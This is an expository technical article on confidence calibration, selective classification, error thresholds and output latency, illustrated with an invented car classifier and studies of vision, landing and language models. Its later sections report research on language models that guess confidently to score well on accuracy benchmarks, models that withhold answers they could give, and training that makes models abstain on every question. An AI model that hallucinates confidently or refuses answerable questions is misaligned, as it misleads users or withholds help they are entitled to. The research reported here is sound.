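In the invented car's image, a person 80 metres away in heavy rain may cover only a few blurred pixels, which would fit a person or a road sign equally well. More training images would not settle which it is, but a better sensor might. By contrast, the image of a person lying on a low recumbent bicycle in bright sunshine is clear. If the training data contained no such bicycles, the difficulty comes entirely from what the network has not learned.

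The guideword "more" is a particular concern in the second case. According to Sicking and colleagues, estimates that a network produces directly, such as softmax scores, are mostly meant to measure noise in the data, while ensembles and dropout typically approximate uncertainty in the model itself. The softmax score for the recumbent bicycle might thus be 0.95 for "other", because the network's raw scores for the classes can be far apart even when the input resembles nothing in the training data. The members of an ensemble might disagree about the bicycle, but this isn't guaranteed, since networks trained on the same images can share the same gap.

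### Rulers on skin images

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested the common assumption that an unfamiliar feature in an image makes a model less confident. They used photographs of skin lesions, some of which contained a ruler, and ultrasound images of breasts, some of which contained annotations. Neither artefact helps with the diagnosis. They trained two kinds of network only on images without these artefacts, then tested the networks on 478 images that had them. They also made a counterfactual version of each of these 478 images by manually covering the artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. The difference between a network's outputs for the two versions shows the artefact's effect.

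In some cases the artefact raised the softmax score to a level comparable with the scores for ordinary images. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest two reasons. The artefact may resemble a pattern associated with a particular diagnosis in the training data, and earlier theoretical work has shown that networks of a common type can give high scores to inputs far from anything in training.

They then tested how well the score identified images with artefacts. For the rulers, it did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 for one network and 0.52 for the other. Averaging an ensemble gave 0.50 and 0.53, and dropout did no better, which counts against relying on either method to reveal gaps in what a network has learned. A method that ignores the score and instead measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images did much better, with AUROCs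 of 0.77 and 0.73.

But the distance was no better than the score at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. On the ultrasound images, the distance got 0.53 and 0.52, while the score got 0.66 and 0.62. A model can diagnose an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that checking the distance first and then the score gave the most trustworthy results but discarded more images.

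They found that, among images that had artefacts and passed the score's threshold, the share that the network got right only because of the artefact went up. A team that validated the threshold by counting errors would see good accuracy above it and have no sign that this accuracy depended on rulers.

The study used small datasets and two fairly old network designs, so its figures should not be applied to a car. It does show that "more" can apply to the confidence score for exactly the inputs where an engineer would expect "less".

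### How well calibrated vision models are

According to Hekler and colleagues, Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were systematically overconfident, and many later studies found the same. Minderer and colleagues then found that newer designs were better calibrated and more robust to dataset shift.

Hekler and colleagues compared three recent network designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a large set of web photographs in a thousand classes. The recent networks were more accurate but tended to be underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2 per cent of images correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8 per cent correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. Calibration is therefore largely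 solvable for photographs like those in the training set, provided that someone applies the correction.

Some models reach moderate ECE values without correction. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that matches images with text, with no extra training for the task, averaged an ECE of 4.43 per cent and an accuracy of 74.3 per cent over ten collections of images. The ECE ranged from 1.60 to 9.12 per cent across the collections, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one.

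Dataset shift can worsen calibration without any change in the model. Suppose that, among labels with a score of 0.9, the invented classifier is right 98 per cent of the time in daylight and 58 per cent at night. If four fifths of the test images show daylight, it is right 90 per cent of the time overall and the score looks calibrated. If the car then goes to a place where half the driving is at night, that figure falls to 78 per cent, although the classifier, the score and the threshold are the same.

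Hekler and colleagues tested the effect of shift using two collections of new photographs and 95 versions of ImageNet artificially degraded with effects such as fog, snow and motion blur at five levels of severity. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, but the recent ones had started out underconfident, so they moved closer to calibration. On one of the new collections, ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older networks and fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the recent ones.

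This is only partly reassuring, because two deviations that happen to offset each other are not a safeguard. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence and with it the offset. For EVA, another recent network, the correction made the ECE worse than no correction at the two highest levels of degradation, by 0.018 and 0.034. The advantage under shift also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on skin images, where calibration error rose along with classification error for every design. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to training on vast amounts of similar data. A classifier that a car maker adapts to its own limited set of road images may well be closer to the skin-image case.

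Newer measurements show how large the errors can get:

- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under simulated cloud. At the third level of severity the ECE was 0.400, and after temperature scaling it was 0.403. The engineers had fitted the temperature to clear images, so the correction contained no information about clouds. Ensembles helped only in part. A different final layer, based on a Gaussian process (a statistical method whose uncertainty typically grows away from the training data), roughly halved the signed error under heavy cloud.
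- *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECE values above 55 per cent for uncorrected networks that learned from photographs and then had to classify sketches. Its own correction, designed for shift, often brought the error below 15 per cent. That is a great improvement and still three times the error of the invented classifier.

Street scenes are closest to the braking example. netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025) reports on a funded research project that compared four ways of estimating the uncertainty of a small object detector. The project trained the detectors on driving scenes in mostly clear weather, then tested them in fog, in rain and on unfamiliar datasets. On all four measures of uncertainty, the plain confidence score beat an ensemble, dropout and a method that directly predicts its own uncertainty. On an ordinary processor, the plain detector handled about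 21 images a second. The dropout version handled fewer than 7, which would be too slow for the invented car's ten labels a second.

This result seems to conflict with Landgraf's use of ensembles as the standard to match, but the netidee ensemble was a weaker version that copied only some components of the network. The netidee measures also mostly assess how well a score separates correct detections from false ones. The plain score did this best of the four, but it could still have been consistently too high, in which case a fixed threshold of 0.7 would let through more errors than a confidence of 0.7 implies.

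### How well calibrated language models are

The most widely reported figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge and had models state their confidence along with each answer. All the models tested had root-mean-square (RMS) calibration errors above 70 per cent. An RMS error squares the gap in each band before averaging, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in an ECE. The invented test has an RMS error of 0.055 and an ECE of 0.047, so the two measures should not be compared directly.

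Calibration on this benchmark has since improved, but unevenly. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026, the most accurate entry answered 54.8 per cent of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 per cent. The entry below it answered 46.5 per cent correctly and had an error of 20 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 46.4 and 44.3 per cent, but their calibration errors were 51 and 38 per cent. Every entry that answered fewer than 10 per cent correctly had an error of 69 per cent or more.

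Part of that pattern is arithmetic. A model that is right 10 per cent of the time and always states 90 per cent confidence has an error of 80 percentage points, and the error could not be that large if the model were right half the time. The choice of questions also matters. Phan and colleagues rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer, so those models' stated confidence was almost bound to look too high on the questions that remained. The figures are better evidence of how models behave on questions chosen to be too hard for them than of their confidence in everyday use.

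Some of the apparent overconfidence also came from errors in the reference. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the benchmark and revised faulty questions. On the full set, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4 to 48.2 per cent and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, the calibration error fell from 74 to 45. The benchmark had counted answers as confidently wrong when the question or the official answer was at fault. A mislabelled test image would affect the invented classifier's ECE in the same way.

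ffrench-Constant and colleagues used questions that nobody had filtered against models. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered each question three times. The models are no longer the newest, but the test is unusual in showing all four guidewords at work on a score.

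The guideword "more" describes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the highest ECE, 0.344. Most of its confidence values were either near 25 per cent or above 80 per cent, and they had little relation to the share of correct answers. It therefore failed on separation as well as calibration. GPT-5 at its standard setting had an ECE of 0.067, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069. A single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had 0.053.

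The guideword "Less" describes the confidence of the better models on the unknowable questions. They tended to output a confidence of 25 per cent, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but they were right far more often than that.

The guideword "No" applies to refusals. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in 18.7 per cent of cases. Across all models, most refusals came on questions about the wording of books, and most of those were over copyright, so a missing score usually did not reflect uncertainty. The researchers counted each refusal as a random answer with 25 per cent confidence, because leaving refusals out would have made the models that refused most often on hard questions look better.

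The differences between the three runs illustrate "unstable". The ECE of GPT-5 at its low setting averaged 0.078, with a standard deviation of 0.027. Claude Sonnet 4 varied by only 0.003, but its average was much worse, at 0.169. A score can be consistent and still wrong, and a test that only repeats the same questions and looks for changes would miss the error.

Calibration errors can be much smaller on a routine task. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested three models that extracted facts from police crash reports and gave each fact a probability. Measured against human labels for 2,465 pairs of a report and a fact, their calibration errors were 0.0027, 0.0231 and 0.0282. Two of the three were general-purpose language models, and their accuracy differed more from each other than from that of the specialised model. The study concludes that calibration depends on the individual model,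 not the type of model. A team that replaces one language model with another should therefore measure calibration again, even if the task and the prompt stay the same.

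## Wrong with high confidence, correct with low confidence

In the invented car, the score determines only whether a label reaches the braking logic, so calibration affects the car only by moving scores across the 0.7 threshold.

### The four cells

Each label is either correct or wrong and has high or low confidence, so it falls into one of four cells. The table shows these cells for the invented test of 1,000 labels, assuming that the high band starts at a score of 0.9.

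| Threshold | Accepted, correct | Accepted, wrong | Withheld, correct | Withheld, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 826 | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 727 | 123 | 99 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 552 | 48 | 274 | 126 |

An accepted error is a wrong label that reaches the braking logic, such as "other, 0.90" for a person in the road. A withheld correct label is one whose confidence is too low for it to reach the braking logic, such as "pedestrian, 0.62" for a real pedestrian.

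Of every 1,000 labels, a threshold of 0.7 withholds 51 wrong ones and 99 correct ones, or about 1.9 correct labels for each error. Raising the threshold to 0.9 withholds another 75 wrong labels and another 175 correct ones, or about 2.3 for each error. The total withheld rises from 150 to 400.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how bad an accepted error is. Suppose an accepted correct label earns one point, a withheld label earns nothing and an accepted error loses L points. A label with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, so accepting it pays only if

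p > L / (1 + L)

For the whole test, accepting every label scores 826 − 174L points, the 0.7 threshold scores 727 − 123L and the 0.9 threshold scores 552 − 48L. Accepting every label is best if L is below 1.94, and the car's actual threshold of 0.7 is best only between 1.94 and 2.33. The 0.9 threshold is best from 2.33 to 11.5, and above that the system would do better to withhold every label.

The rule also depends on the score being calibrated. With L = 3, accepting a label scored 0.75 should break even, but only 70 per cent of labels in the overconfident middle band are right, so accepting them loses an average of 0.2 points per label.

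Researchers call this set-up selective classification, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970. Its two standard measures are coverage, the fraction of inputs for which the model gives an answer, and selective risk, the average loss on those inputs. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the invented classifier has 85 per cent coverage and 14.5 per cent selective risk at a threshold of 0.7, and 60 per cent coverage and 8 per cent selective risk at 0.9.

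A team can also start from the accuracy that accepted outputs must reach. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) picks the threshold that meets this requirement with the greatest coverage. Of the two thresholds in the table, 0.7 would satisfy a requirement of 85 per cent and 0.9 a requirement of 90. Neither comes near the level in Sicking and colleagues' medical example, where a system must not segment a scan unless it is 99.5 per cent certain. Checking such a requirement also takes a lot of data, since even 600 independent accepted outputs without an error would only just support a claim of 99.5 per cent accuracy at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

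### The remaining error rate

The four cells came into comparisons of uncertainty methods partly through safety research. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, objected that earlier comparisons mostly measured calibration and ignored how severe different errors are. They proposed two rates:

- The remaining error rate is the number of accepted errors divided by all outputs.
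- The remaining accuracy rate is the number of accepted correct outputs divided by all outputs.

At a threshold of 0.7, the invented classifier has a remaining error rate of 12.3 per cent and a remaining accuracy rate of 72.7 per cent. At 0.9, these rates are 4.8 and 55.2 per cent. The remaining accuracy rate equals coverage multiplied by the accuracy of accepted outputs.

The remaining error rate is the number of wrong labels a classifier accepts divided by all its outputs. A classifier that accepted only 10 labels out of 1,000 and got 5 of them wrong would have a remaining error rate of 0.5 per cent, although half of the labels it passed on were wrong. A hazard analyst can use this rate to work out how often the system will act on an error. The consumer of the labels needs the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted labels, to judge how far to trust a label it receives.

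Henne and colleagues compared five methods: the softmax score, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs, an ensemble of seven networks, learned confidence and evidential deep learning. In learned confidence, the network has an extra output that gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. Training mixes the true answer into the prediction in the proportion 1 − c and adds a penalty of −log c, so a lower c improves the prediction but increases the penalty. Evidential deep learning replaces the softmax scores with a distribution over possible scores, and a wider spread indicates that the network has less evidence.

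They tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005 on three collections of images:

- **Handwritten digits.** The remaining error rate could fall from 0.3 per cent to below 0.1 with only a slight loss of accuracy. Henne and colleagues warn that these differences often come down to a handful of images.
- **Small photographs in ten classes, such as cars and dogs.** The rate could fall from almost 12 per cent to 2 per cent, if the user accepted a remaining accuracy rate of 75 per cent. That sacrifices roughly 13 correct labels for every 10 errors removed.
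- **German traffic signs in 43 classes.** The softmax score did surprisingly well, but no threshold could push its error rate as low as the other methods could go. Evidential deep learning performed so poorly that Henne and colleagues left it out.

Ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three. Learned confidence came second on the photographs, but Henne and colleagues ran it on a much larger network than the other methods because it worked better there, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. Learned confidence also tended to be low for correct outputs. The softmax score was much less useful on the larger network than on the small one.

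Fraunhofer, the institute behind the study, later published a plain account, *How to teach an AI to question itself*. The account reports that the results change with the network design and with dataset shift, and concludes that no method is best for every use.

The elaborate methods do less well in later benchmarks. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many of them on ImageNet with a larger standard network, measuring accuracy as the system withheld more and more outputs. A single ordinary network was highly competitive, as it had been in the street-scene comparison by netidee, and consistently beat the evidential methods. The methods that did better than the single network represented uncertainty in different ways, and Hofman and colleagues suspect that this choice matters less than how the underlying ensemble is built. Ensembles were clearly better than a single network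 at recognising images unlike anything in the training data.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that a better AUROC does not guarantee better accuracy at each level of coverage. A weak classifier whose many errors are easy to spot can have a high AUROC and still give its consumer worse labels than a strong classifier would.

### Is an accepted error the worst case?

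Henne and colleagues consider the accepted error the most critical of the four outcomes. If a network confidently classifies a pedestrian as a static object, the result can be disastrous, but the same mistake with low confidence can trigger a fallback that avoids a collision. They assume a monitor surrounds the learned component and switches to a verified safe path when it detects a fault.

The argument has three premises: the consumer acts only on accepted outputs, withholding an output leads to a safe fallback, and nothing downstream catches an accepted error. Each is true of some systems but not others.

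The second premise already fails for the invented car, which has no fallback and simply drives on when the system withholds a label.

| What the classifier reports | If accepted | If withheld |
|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian", correctly | brakes for a person | drives on towards a person |
| "Pedestrian" for a lamp post | brakes for nothing | drives on, as it should |
| "Other", correctly | drives on, as it should | drives on, as it should |
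| "Other" for a person | drives on towards a person | drives on towards a person |

The threshold makes a difference only in the first two rows. Withholding a false "other" makes nobody safer, and withholding a correct "pedestrian" is as dangerous as accepting a false "other". Raising the threshold would therefore make the car less cautious, even if an engineer intended the opposite. If 60 of the 175 correct labels lost by raising the threshold to 0.9 were "pedestrian", the car would ignore 60 more correct reports of a person, and the only benefit would be less needless braking.

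If the engineers add a fallback that makes the car brake hard whenever the system withholds a label, this may be safe in a quiet street, but on a motorway with a lorry close behind it could cause the tail-end collision that Molloy and McDermid warn of. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would remove 75 accepted errors but add 250 hard stops, because the car would brake whether the withheld label was correct or wrong. The change does more harm than good if an average hard stop is more than 30 per cent as harmful as an average accepted error.

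The first premise describes software well, but not people. If a hospital monitor also shows its low-confidence alerts, marked as doubtful, and most of them are false, clinicians who see dozens a day will learn to ignore them, including the few that are correct. They may also respond more slowly to the confident alerts, since both appear on the same screen. The harm from one doubtful alert then depends on how many others there are, which a count of accepted errors would not show.

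The third premise fails if the car also has a radar that triggers the brakes for any solid object in its path, whatever the label. Most false "other" labels would then do no harm. The car would still brake for a false "pedestrian", so the false "other", the more dangerous of the two accepted errors, could become the less important one. The radar helps less if it fails in the same situations as the camera, and a child who steps out from behind a parked van is difficult for both.

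### Errors larger than the claimed bound

A numeric output is rarely exactly right, so "correct" has to mean close enough. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) explains the well-developed definition used in satellite navigation for aircraft, which compares three distances. The error is the distance between the estimated and the true position. The protection level is an upper bound on the error, calculated during the flight, that should hold with a specified probability even if a faulty measurement has gone undetected. The alert limit is the largest error tolerable for safe operation.

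The pilots never know the error, so the system counts as available if the protection level is below the alert limit. If the protection level is above the limit, the system counts as unavailable and the crew relies on other instruments. The invented cases below assume an alert limit of 10 metres.

| Error | Protection level | System | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 6 m | available | sound guidance |
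| 8 m | 6 m | available | misleading information |
| 14 m | 6 m | available | hazardous misleading information |
| 4 m | 15 m | unavailable | a good position withheld |
| 14 m | 15 m | unavailable | a bad position withheld |

Hazardous misleading information is the numeric version of an accepted error, and withholding a good position corresponds to withholding a correct label. The 8-metre error has no counterpart among the four cells, because the claimed bound was false but the position was still good enough to use. Such cases are valuable in testing because they reveal wrong bounds before anyone is harmed.

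Engineers now want similar guarantees for aircraft that land by camera. A neural network finds the corners of the runway in the image, and a solver uses them to calculate the camera's position and orientation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes such a network, trained to estimate the uncertainty of each corner's location. The paper also adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a check used in satellite navigation receivers, to reject faulty outputs.

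RAIM needs more measurements than unknowns. Four corners provide eight pixel coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation take six numbers. The solver finds the best fit, and the disagreement that remains is called the residual. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the measurements. Bruvik and colleagues define the probability of hazardous misleading information as

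P(error > alert limit and residual < threshold)

Some faults leave almost no residual. If the network misplaces the corners in just the way that a sideways shift of the aircraft would, the solver finds an excellent fit to the wrong position. Bruvik and colleagues therefore look for the worst undetected fault and calculate

protection level = worst slope × λ + k × σ

The slope is the position error that a fault causes for each unit of residual. The number λ describes the largest fault that the test could still miss with the permitted probability. The last term covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate and k depends on the permitted risk. Each direction and each angle has its own bound.

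The bound depends on assumptions about the network that have less support than the corresponding assumptions about satellites. Operators have historical records of satellite faults, but Bruvik and colleagues have no calibrated fault statistics for neural networks that locate corners. They assume that each corner fails independently with the same probability, and leave measuring that probability to future work. With four corners, the method can monitor only one fault at a time. If one corner in 1,000 is faulty, independence implies two faulty corners in about six images in a million. Glare at one end of the runway, or a mistaken edge, could make two corners faulty at once far more often than that.

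The protection level is also proportional to the network's noise estimate. If an overconfident network estimates half the true noise for every coordinate, the protection level is half as large as it should be. With four corners, the residual test, set to give one false alarm in 100,000, would reject only about 6 per cent of these images, because most of the excess error looks like ordinary disagreement.

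*LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a collection of runway images, describes vision-only landing as technically feasible but notes that most work relies on proprietary data or a single simulator. This makes it hard for others to check whether the reported uncertainties hold at an unfamiliar airport.

Some consumers use confidence as a weight rather than a threshold. In the landing system that *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes, a filter merges the camera's estimate with those from other sensors, weighting each by its stated uncertainty. The paper calls calibrated uncertainty a functional requirement there rather than a diagnostic extra. If the camera's typical error is 4 metres and another sensor's is 2, the best weights are 20 per cent for the camera and 80 per cent for the other sensor. If the camera wrongly reports a typical error of 1 metre, it gets 80 per cent.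 Such a system does not accept or withhold outputs, and the guideword "more" applied to confidence leads to a gradual deviation with no visible moment of failure.

### Confident false answers from language models

The four cells also apply to language models. An answer is an accepted output, because the user can act on it, and "I don't know" is a withheld one. The accepted errors are plausible false statements, usually called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which a model was asked for the first author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three dates, all wrong.

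The paper, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, argues that such errors persist partly because of how developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". In the terms used above, L is 0, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday is right about once in 365 times. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks in the paper's table grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers select and tune models on such scores, which favors models that guess.

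OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy, but a penalty of only 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put it behind. With a penalty of one point, both models would score below zero, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat them.

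The proposed remedy is to state in the question that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the rule for L from the invented classifier, solved for the penalty. The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5 and 9 when t is 0.9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a penalty of 100 in its prompts for 11 leading models, which means a model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent confident.

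*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on four leading models from 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. To reduce hallucinations, each model answers twice and judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they do not. The table shows average scores without and with this method.

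| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty 1, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

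The method looks harmful for every model when it is scored on plain accuracy and the question doesn't state the scoring, which supports the claim that accuracy leaderboards discourage it. With a one-point penalty, the method helps whether or not the question states the scoring, so the penalty itself accounts for much of the benefit. The gains in the "accuracy, scoring stated" column are not quite comparable, because in that condition the second step picks the better of two answers and never abstains. The experiment measures which scoring would favour the method, but doesn't test whether developers would train more reliable models if leaderboards changed.

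Stating the stakes alters the models' behaviour. Grok 4's score with a one-point penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the penalty was stated and nothing else changed. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more questions when told that errors carried no penalty, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, which suggests that it had been withholding correct answers to roughly 9 per cent of the questions. An ordinary benchmark can't reveal these withheld answers, because "I don't know" leaves no answer to mark. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they were still answering far too often.

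*Why Language Models Hallucinate* came from a group mostly at OpenAI, and other researchers have broadly accepted its account of scoring while adding further causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes hallucination to training on human preferences, which can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive.

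Training experiments support the mechanism and also show that penalizing wrong answers can easily make models abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) found that rewarding only correct answers eliminated abstention and left a high rate of hallucination. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one often led models to abstain on every question. Early in training, a model is right less than half the time on hard questions, so it gets more reward by abstaining, and once it always abstains it has no successes to learn from. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

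Instructions to abstain can have the same side effect. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), two models given such instructions stopped giving any false answers but also declined 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered. The test had only 50 items, so that 10 per cent is a few questions at most.

A model can also give a correct answer with so little confidence that the user ignores it. A nurse who asks a chatbot for a dose, for example, may get the right number with so many warnings that she looks elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstained leaves out phrases such as "I would guess". On a worksheet, such an answer would be "confidence too low", and its consequence would depend on whether the nurse finds the dose somewhere else in time.

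## No output and late output

The hypothetical car brakes only when its braking logic receives a "pedestrian" label. If no label arrives, the car drives on, whatever the reason. The guidewords "no" and "late" don't identify that reason, because together they cover five cases that need different responses.

| Case | What happens | How the braking logic could detect it | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
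| Crash | the classifier program stops | a timer runs out before a message arrives | slow down and warn the driver |
| Empty result | the classifier reports no objects | only another sensor can reveal a mistake | drive on unless another sensor disagrees |
| Abstention | the system withholds a label scored below 0.7 | the message lists the withheld candidate | ease off and wait for the next frame |
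| Late output | a label arrives 300 ms after its deadline | the timer runs out, as in a crash | slow down, then check whether the label still applies |
| Stale output | a label arrives on time but describes an old image | the image's capture time is too old | correct for the distance travelled, or discard the label |

So far the invented classifier has sent only accepted labels, so the braking logic receives nothing after a crash, an empty result or an abstention. Engineers can separate these cases by making the classifier send a message every 100 ms, even when it has nothing to report. Each message should list any withheld candidates and give the time when the camera took the image. If the timer then runs out before a message arrives, the classifier has crashed or the message is late. The braking logic can't distinguish the two at that point, but it should slow the vehicle in both cases.

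An empty result is the hardest to catch because it looks the same as a correct report of an empty road. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a detector found fewer objects in rain than in clear weather or fog, and at night it found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses. A timer would not catch these missed detections, though a radar might.

An abstention contains more information than an empty result, because the system has found something it can't classify. If the braking logic received "pedestrian, 0.62" marked as doubtful, it could ease off the accelerator for a frame or two with little downside.

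### What 300 milliseconds cost

At 13.9 metres a second, a delay of 300 ms means 4.2 metres of travel. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network ...*, add this distance to the braking distance:

d = v² / (2a) + vL

Here v is the speed, a the maximum deceleration and L the delay. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the invented car needs 12.1 metres to stop without the delay and about 16.3 metres with it. A braking car loses more than half its speed in the last third of the distance, so losing a few metres of braking can leave it moving fast. If the car would otherwise have stopped just short of a person, a 300 ms delay makes it hit them at about 29 km/h.

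Engineers can create such a delay while trying to fix another problem. Suppose they fill the gaps left by withheld labels by reusing the previous frame's label. If the classifier withholds three labels in a row, the third reused label is 300 ms old and describes the scene from 4.2 metres back. If that label was "other", the car drives on, and the log shows a valid label for every frame. The braking logic could have detected the abstention, but it can detect the stale output that replaced it only if the reused label keeps its original capture time.

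Weng and Yun tested delay in a driving simulator, using a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The car kept following the previous command while each new one was delayed. With delays of up to 100 ms, it completed 92 to 100 per cent of its routes and collided in at most a quarter of the runs. At 200 ms, it completed at most 8 per cent of its routes and collided in at least 83 per cent of the runs. Each configuration had only 12 runs. Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands to match the longer delays, so the poorer results may be partly due to less frequent commands.

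At the invented car's speed, 200 ms adds less than 3 metres to the stopping distance, which is too little to explain it. Weng and Yun also point to steering, where each correction is based on a position the car has already left, which makes the control loop less stable. A team that derives its deadline from stopping distance alone could therefore allow too much delay for steering.

### Why some inputs take longer

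Delay depends partly on what is in front of the camera. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed several detectors on road images. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. The time its final processing step took rose almost in proportion to the number of objects it detected, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.43 for YOLOv3, which works from a fixed number of candidate boxes.

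The hypothetical classifier labels candidates one by one. If each takes 5 ms, it can label 20 in the 100 ms between frames. Outside a school at closing time there might be 40 candidates, and the last label would arrive after 200 ms. The labels are latest where the vehicle could hit the most people, and a test on quiet roads would not show this delay.

Rain had the opposite effect. When Liu and colleagues added increasingly heavy artificial rain to their images, the average time fell from 321 to 309 ms for Faster R-CNN and from 229 to 190 ms for a lane detector, because the networks proposed fewer objects and lanes to process. A team that monitored only the delay would see it improve while the networks detected fewer objects and lanes.

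Some variation in run time has nothing to do with the input. For LaneNet, another lane detector, the slowest and fastest runs on the same input differed by 282 ms, although the average run took 82 ms. This makes it hard to choose a deadline. A deadline above the worst observed time of 340 ms would waste about 180 ms on most runs, because more than 95 per cent finish within 160 ms. But a deadline of 160 ms could make up to one label in 20 late, or one every two seconds at ten labels a second.

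An output can also be late even when every computation finishes on time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a test in clear weather in which a vehicle partly hid a stop sign, and the system detected the sign too late for a safe approach at 30 miles per hour. A timer on the messages would not have detected this delay.

Language models take longer when the prompt is longer and when they write more, including any reasoning before the answer. An average response time can hide the slow calls. In *DriveMind* (2025), a small network drives a simulated car and the system calls a language model about once every 100 steps. Each call takes 2,975 ms, but the paper spreads this over 100 steps and reports an average of 38.81 ms per step, or about 25 decisions a second. If a car travelling at about 50 km/h had to wait for the call, it would cover 41 metres.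 The system also checks each scene for novelty, so the slow calls probably come in unfamiliar scenes, where a quick response may matter most.

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) measured how long general-purpose models take to drive a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones. The car could keep moving while a model computed its next command. The median time between a model's previous action and its next driving command was 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 for Grok 4.6 and 22.2 for Claude Fable 5.1. With Astra in control, the car travelled a median of about 4 metres between the capture of the last image and the start of the resulting command. That is roughly as far as the invented car travels in 300 ms, although the Corolla was moving at walking pace. Fable's best attempt ended after it commanded a gentle right turn when its last image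 was 20 seconds old.

An early version of the test software tried to compensate for the delay. In one run, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model planned, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer where the plan began. In the final version, every response to the model includes a timestamp and the age of the image. Each command also has a time limit, after which the car brakes. Braking handles a software crash, a time-out and a call that never returns without requiring the software to identify which one occurred, though it is much less suitable on a motorway than in an empty car park.

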